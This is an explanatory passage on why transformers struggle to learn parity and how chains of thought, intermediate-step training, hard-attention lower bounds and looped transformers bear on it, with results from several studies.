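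Sharpness measures how much a small random change to the weights alters the output. Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness depends on sensitivity, so it becomes trivial for such steps. To check this, they trained an encoder-decoder transformer to write the running parities. Its sharpness was still low at about 300 bits and rose little with length, whereas in their networks without a scratchpad, sharpness rose steadily as length increased from 4 to 30 bits.

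This works only if the network reads its earlier results back as input. The transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained in 2020 also output the running parity at every position, but they did so in a single pass, so the output at position 50 still depended on 50 separate bits.

A network that computes parity in steps has to find the right bit each time, which is why index hints helped in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. A mistake at one step also reverses every later result. A network that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 500 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time.

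### Training on the intermediate results

Intermediate results can also help with k-parity, where the learner does not know which bits matter. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) arranges the k relevant bits in a tree. The network computes the parity of each pair of bits, then the parity of each pair of results, and so on up to the answer. For k = 32, this takes 31 parity computations over five levels.

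Their transformer has one layer with one head, and it writes these results in turn. They simplify it by making the attention scores depend only on position and choosing the feedforward function in advance. Bits are written as +1 and −1, so two equal bits average to 1 or −1 and two different bits average to 0. The function turns 1 and −1 into "even" and 0 into "odd", so training only has to find which two positions each step should attend to. They also assume that k is a power of two and that the input strings are uniformly random.

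Under these assumptions, one gradient update is enough, with high probability, if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the string length. The loss has to include the errors on all intermediate results. Training also uses teacher forcing, so the network sees the correct earlier results instead of its own.

Multiplying an intermediate result by the values at the right pair of positions gives 1 on every example. For a wrong pair, the product is 1 and −1 about equally often, so its average over 10,000 examples is only about 0.01. The gradient contains these averages, so it raises the scores of the right positions most.

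The labels thus divide one infeasible search into many small ones. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, but only 2,016 ways to choose two. However, producing the labels requires knowing which bits are relevant, so the training data already contains part of the solution. This is not a problem for the parity of all bits, because anyone can work out the running results.

Kim and Suzuki also prove that without intermediate results, methods that use slightly inaccurate gradients cannot learn the task in a polynomial number of steps when k is proportional to the string length. The proof allows worst-case errors in the gradients. It also requires a huge number of candidate parities, so it does not cover the parity of all bits.

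Without teacher forcing, early mistakes cause errors in later results. Kim and Suzuki show that the model can still learn parity in log₂ k updates (five for k = 32), but this requires three changes to the method. Each level can attend only to lower levels. A filter uses extra unlabeled random strings to detect when the previous level is still uninformative, and sets later outputs to zero while it is. Finally, they round the weights to whole numbers after every update.

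They tested the idea on 64-bit strings with 100,000 examples and smaller learning rates than in the theorems. For k = 32, a network trained only on final answers stayed at chance. Adding the intermediate labels alone reduced the errors on the intermediate results, but the final answers stayed at chance. With either teacher forcing or the filter, the network solved the task.

### Rewards and labels

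Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs it samples. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of tree. They also use a one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on position, and they take k to be a power of two. A fixed mask lets each level attend only to the level directly below it. Their theorems use the sign of the gradient, averaged over all input strings, so there is no sampling noise.

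| What the training rewards or corrects | Updates needed for k = 32 |
|---|---|
| Each step, judged by the model's own previous step (reinforcement learning) | 1 |
| Each step, with the correct previous steps supplied (supervised, teacher forcing) | 1 |
| Each step, compared with a fixed correct chain (supervised, no teacher forcing) | 5, one per level |
| Only the final answer (reinforcement learning) | no guarantee, because the signal is tiny |

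To see how the first and third rows differ, suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1, so the correct chain is 1, 1, 0, but the model wrongly writes 0 as its second result. Its third result should now be 1, the exclusive or of the 0 it wrote and the last bit. The method in the first row rewards this answer, so the model can learn the third step even though the second was wrong. Supervised training in the third row penalises the same answer, because the fixed chain has 0 in third place. That label only becomes useful once the model gets the second step right, which is why supervised training learns one level at a time.

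The last row has the same problem as ordinary training on k-parity, because almost nothing in the gradient depends on the target. Lyu and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in learning to whether each step gets feedback that fits the model's input at that step, not to reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning also proceeds level by level if the rewards come from a fixed correct chain.

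### How short the chain can be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unique hard attention, where each head reads a single position, a chain of thought for parity must grow at least linearly with the input length. Writing the running parity after each bit meets this bound, so no other chain can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

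Amiri and colleagues build on Hahn's impossibility proof, which fixes a small share of the input bits so that every vector the network computes from the input depends on at most c of the remaining bits, for some constant c. They then handle the chain one symbol at a time.

1. Take the first symbol that the transformer writes and go through the attention heads behind it, starting in the lowest layer.
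2. For each head, find the position that could reach the highest score. The vector there depends on at most c free bits. Fix those bits to the values that give this score. The head now reads that position whatever the other bits are.
3. With H heads in each of L layers, this uses up at most c × H × L bits and determines the symbol. Move on to the next symbol and repeat.

Fixing at most c × H × L × M bits can make a whole chain of M symbols, including the answer, independent of the remaining bits. If M grows more slowly than the length of the string, a long enough string has bits left over. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong for some strings.

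The result holds even with a different transformer for every input length, any positional encoding and an unlimited vocabulary in the chain, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay bounded. It also shows that hard attention either recognises a regular language without any chain or needs a chain of linear length. But c can be enormous, as in Hahn's proof, so the theorem gives no useful minimum chain length for a string of 500 bits.

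An experiment by Amiri and colleagues gives a better idea of the length needed in practice. They trained ordinary softmax transformers with two layers and two heads on strings of 1 to 500 bits, using a separate network for each input length and chain length. Networks that wrote only every kth running parity succeeded across the input lengths when k was at most about 3, or about 167 written results for 500 bits. A step that covers three bits has a sensitivity of 4, which fits the idea that each step must have low sensitivity. Because every network was tested at its training length, the experiment does not show whether the chains work on longer strings.

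Writing more symbols helps little if they contain no intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues prove that if the chain of thought consists only of meaningless dots, the number of dots a hard-attention transformer needs grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. About 2ⁿ dots are enough for n bits, because each dot can check whether the input equals one particular string, but that is about a million dots for 20 bits. In their softmax experiments, dots also helped much less than running parities, even when there were many more dots than bits.

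The linear bound does not apply to soft attention because step 2 of the proof fails. A head that averages still gets a contribution from every other position, however high one position's score is. No such bound can exist for what soft attention can compute, since Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether training can find a shorter chain, but they expect soft attention to need a chain in practice, because high sensitivity makes training hard for soft attention too.

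The bound extends to some more familiar tasks, such as multiplying two binary numbers. The middle digit of the result is the parity of many products of bit pairs plus the carry from lower positions, and hard attention also needs a chain of linear length to compute it. Transformers trained on 12-digit binary multiplication without a chain got the first and last digits right but lost accuracy in the middle.

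### Pairing bits with more layers

A transformer can use its layers to combine bits in parallel, instead of one after another in a chain. The first layer could compute the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits, the second the parity of each pair of results, and so on. For 101110, the three pairs give 1, 0 and 1. The next layer combines the first two results into 1 and passes on the third, and the last layer combines 1 and 1 into 0. Each result depends on only two inputs.

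| Length of the string | Chain with one result per bit | Chain with one result per three bits | Layers in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 500 | 500 | 167 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 333,334 | 20 |

Adding layers as the string grows avoids the impossibility proofs, which assume a fixed number of layers. A transformer with ten layers is deep enough for 1,024 bits, but training may not find the tree. The ten-layer networks of Delétang and colleagues did well on EVEN PAIRS but stayed at chance on parity.

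Test strings longer than the training strings are also a problem because they need a deeper tree. A tree for 40 bits has six levels and one for 500 bits has nine, so training on 40 bits never exercises the last three. Since every layer has its own weights, learning the first six levels does not train the layers needed for the rest.

A looped transformer avoids this by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) run the block n times for n bits instead of using the tree. In the program they describe, each loop moves the input one place to the right and combines the bit that arrives at the answer position with the answer so far. For 101110, the last bit arrives first, and the answer goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

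Fan and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 bits and gave the network only the final answers and the number of loops. The block therefore has to be right after five loops on five-bit strings and after six loops on six-bit strings, which encourages it to learn one step that works every time. The network has no positional encodings and adds the original input back in at each loop. After training, it was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits.

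The network also has to run the right number of loops. On addition and copying, their networks settled on an answer and kept it when the loop continued, but the paper does not report this for parity. At test time the user can supply the number of loops, or run many loops and choose the one where the network is most confident. Choosing separately for each string worked less well on tasks where the answer does not settle.

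The method fails on much longer strings. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained three looped networks on parity with 1 to 20 bits and tested them on 101 to 500 bits. They also froze each network and, using strings of 20 to 40 bits, trained a small linear correction that adjusts the network's internal vectors between loops.

| Network | Accuracy on 101–500 bits | With the correction |
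|---|---|---|
| First | 35.3% | 55.7% |
| Second | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| Third | 45.1% | 73.7% |

The scoring includes any padding after the answer, so guessing would not score exactly 50%, but none of the uncorrected networks comes close to solving the task. The correction also stopped helping the third network on longer strings. Between 505 and 1,000 bits, the network scored 47.6% without the correction and 36.4% with it.

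Part of the trouble was timing. In the third network, the loop with the correct answer came about one loop earlier for every 100 bits, so at 300 bits the network was about three loops ahead. The correction reduced this drift to about a fifth of its original size. In the second network, the drift got worse although accuracy rose slightly, so timing doesn't fully explain the trouble.

Sharing weights also does not force every loop to do the same thing. When Wu and colleagues trained networks to follow a path through a graph, the networks advanced one node per loop in some cases and two in others. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found that looped transformers can handle longer inputs without representing every intermediate state, for example when combining the steps of a finite automaton. Such irregularity can easily cause errors on parity, since a network that misses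 one random bit is wrong half the time.

### Language models

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil et al., 2022) was an early test of scratchpads, on tasks that included parity. It reported that fine-tuned models did badly on longer inputs regardless of model size, but that prompts with a few worked examples and a scratchpad gave much better results.

A few more recent experiments suggest the same, though they are hard to compare. In 2026 experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, none of five language models solved parity at 128 bits with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Amiri and colleagues tested two models that reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, on random strings of 10 to 70 bits. When the models answered correctly, the length of their reasoning grew at least in proportion to the length of the string. In the samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning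 that the researchers read, the model counted all the 1s instead of tracking the parity.

This agrees with the linear bound but is weak evidence for it. A model that writes at length may use more steps than it needs, and the lengths of correct answers do not show how often the model was wrong. Amiri and colleagues treat the result as a basic check. Both models are nearly two years old. The two studies also used different models and string lengths, so comparing them does not show how much the written reasoning helps.

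Amiri and colleagues mention tools as another way to avoid long chains. A program can add up the bits and take the remainder modulo 2 in one line. But if the string is in the prompt, the model still has to copy it into the program, which takes about as many symbols as a chain of running parities. Each copied symbol depends on a single bit, so copying is no more sensitive than the scratchpad. The amount the model writes stops growing with the input only if the program can read the string from a file.
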